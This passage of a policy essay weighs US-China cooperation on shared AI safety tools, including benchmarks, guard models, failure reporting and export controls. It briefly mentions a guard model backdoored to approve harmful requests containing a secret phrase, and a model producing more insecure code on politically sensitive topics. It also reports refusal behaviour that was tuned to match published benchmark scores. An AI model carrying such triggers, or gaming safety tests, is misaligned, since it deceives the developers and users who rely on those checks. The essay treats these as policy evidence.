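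Nobody can read a model's weights in this way. A guard model that approved any harmful request containing a secret phrase could still score well on every benchmark, because the test questions wouldn't contain the phrase. Remler cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the prompt mentioned subjects the Communist Party probably considers sensitive. Ordinary tests could miss this behaviour. The finding doesn't show that anyone planted it, and Remler raises the possibility that some political bias in Chinese models emerges from the training data without explicit instruction.

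Bucknall and colleagues suggest that developers who build verification tools together work in the open and pay large rewards to people who find flaws. This approach would also suit an editing library. Remler wants American companies that host Chinese models to test them for backdoors and publish the results. Either approach would make shared tools safer, whether or not one supports cooperation.

Remler points out that Chinese organisations are legally required to report software vulnerabilities to the government before disclosing them publicly. If the rule applies to a shared safety tool, Chinese security services could learn of a flaw before foreign users do.

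Users can limit the damage a tool can do by running it on a machine with no internet connection or confidential files, and by repeating important results with another group's tool. The argument that users can check what they receive is fairly strong for a small code library but weak for a guard model. A laboratory that distrusts a guard model's weights could train its own classifier on data it has checked.

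### What coordination adds to publication

Blomquist and colleagues define a public good as something available to everyone that one person can use without leaving less for others. A published dataset fits this definition well. The usual worry about public goods is free-riding. Suppose a benchmark costs 10 to build and is worth 6 to each of two countries. Neither will build it alone, even though it is worth 12 to them together. But if it is worth 15 to one of them, that country will build it and the other can use it for free.

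Blomquist and colleagues say that powerful states may sometimes provide safety for their own reasons and benefit everyone by doing so. They add that states acting alone could still provoke each other to race, which might undo some of the benefit.

If the second case is common, open publication may be enough. Thorbecke comes close to this view. She thinks appealing to each side's self-interest is more likely to work than a top-down accord, and she wants more published safety research. Leading Chinese companies have recently begun to publish more, though no treaty requires it. Tencent released an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included outside tests of severe risks, and DeepSeek commissioned a third party to assess whether V4 Pro could escape human control. But Thorbecke also wants companies to share information about risks, which goes beyond publishing papers and code.

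Publication is unsuitable for dangerous test questions, and each country may wait for the other to maintain a shared benchmark.

Failure reports are also lacking. Zhang and Du explain that when a company discloses a failure, everyone can learn from it, but the company suffers the consequences and may reveal a weakness to attackers. Each company would therefore like the others to report while it stays quiet. Companies might be more willing to disclose failures if they all agreed to do so and had a confidential channel for the dangerous details.

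Other writers expect broader benefits. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that laboratories can reduce risk more by coordinating than by working separately, and that working together gives each a stake in the others' standards. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that cooperation improves the chance of finding safety solutions in a given amount of time. Both claims are plausible, but they rest on reasoning about incentives. Comparing a joint project with similar work by separate teams would provide better evidence.

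Coordination also has drawbacks. Anyone can download SafetyBench without a government's permission, but an official joint project could stall during a trade dispute between the two governments. Bucknall and colleagues warn that political pressure could make jointly written protocols less rigorous. Better tools also help only if companies use them. Casper and Mindermann say that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, so incentives to adopt safety measures may matter more than another benchmark, even one built jointly.

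Coordination adds fairly little beyond shared maintenance for ordinary datasets and code. It is most useful where publication would be dangerous or would harm the publisher, as with weapons tests and incident reports, but these cases also require the most trust between partners.

### Suspicion in Washington and Beijing

Remler, a former State Department adviser, speaks for himself, since CNAS takes no institutional positions. He calls support for cooperating with Beijing on shared risks "willfully ignorant" of how the Party uses AI safety as an instrument of state power, though he leaves open whether cooperation has merit on narrow technical questions. He wants the Commerce Department to publish an assessment of each major Chinese model within 72 hours of its release, and the State Department to convene a small group of allies every month. He also supports tighter export controls and investment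 restrictions. His recommendations mainly concern models and the companies that make them, and he doesn't propose banning the use of publicly available safety datasets.

Some of Remler's best evidence concerns refusals of harmful biology questions. Between one release and a later one, the refusal rate fell from 98% to 6% for Tencent's Hunyuan models and from 96% to 7% for ByteDance's Doubao models. The rates recovered only after public benchmarks exposed the fall. Remler infers that Chinese companies adjust their models to match published scores instead of building safety in. Even if he is right, the episode suggests that public tests can change what Chinese companies do.

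The test was SciKnowEval, from Zhejiang University, and Remler's charts of hacking ability use some results from Concordia AI in Beijing. Remler, a leading critic of cooperation, thus relies on Chinese safety work to make his case. His complaint that the UK AI Security Institute had never mentioned a Chinese model is out of date, because the institute published its joint test of Kimi K3 the following month.

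Charles Sun doubts that tighter controls on chip exports would have the intended effect. He argues that when Chinese companies can't buy foreign chips, they depend more on state-subsidised computing power and so have more reason to follow the state's priorities. He accepts that this would no longer hold if Chinese chips became too weak to train competitive models. His argument is about chips, not safety tools, but if he is right, isolating Chinese developers could make foreign safety norms matter less to them.

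Chinese officials have their own suspicions. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development on safety grounds. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), he also wanted the United States to slow China's progress, partly by keeping its restrictions on chip sales. He said, however, that pacing AI globally would require China's cooperation. China's foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

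It is easy to see why a proposal to slow everyone down looked like containment when it included measures aimed at China alone.

Other Chinese commentators are more open to cooperation. ABC News quotes Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, who sees "a growing need" for it. Sun Chenghao wants the two governments to agree on which incidents they must report to each other and to hold regular meetings between officials and technical experts. His colleague Zhou Bo proposes a way to communicate in an AI crisis, with clear conditions for its use, and praises China's emphasis on open-source technology.

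Sharing tools should arouse less suspicion than a plan to slow development, because neither side has to stop building models. Zhang and Du argue that the United States can benefit from narrow safety cooperation without trusting China, sharing frontier models or slowing down. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) cites historical evidence that dialogue can coexist with strategic rivalry. Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to their models in China and want the United States to keep its lead, but also call for cooperation with China on safety. A government could likewise keep its chip controls while its researchers help a Chinese university maintain a public benchmark.
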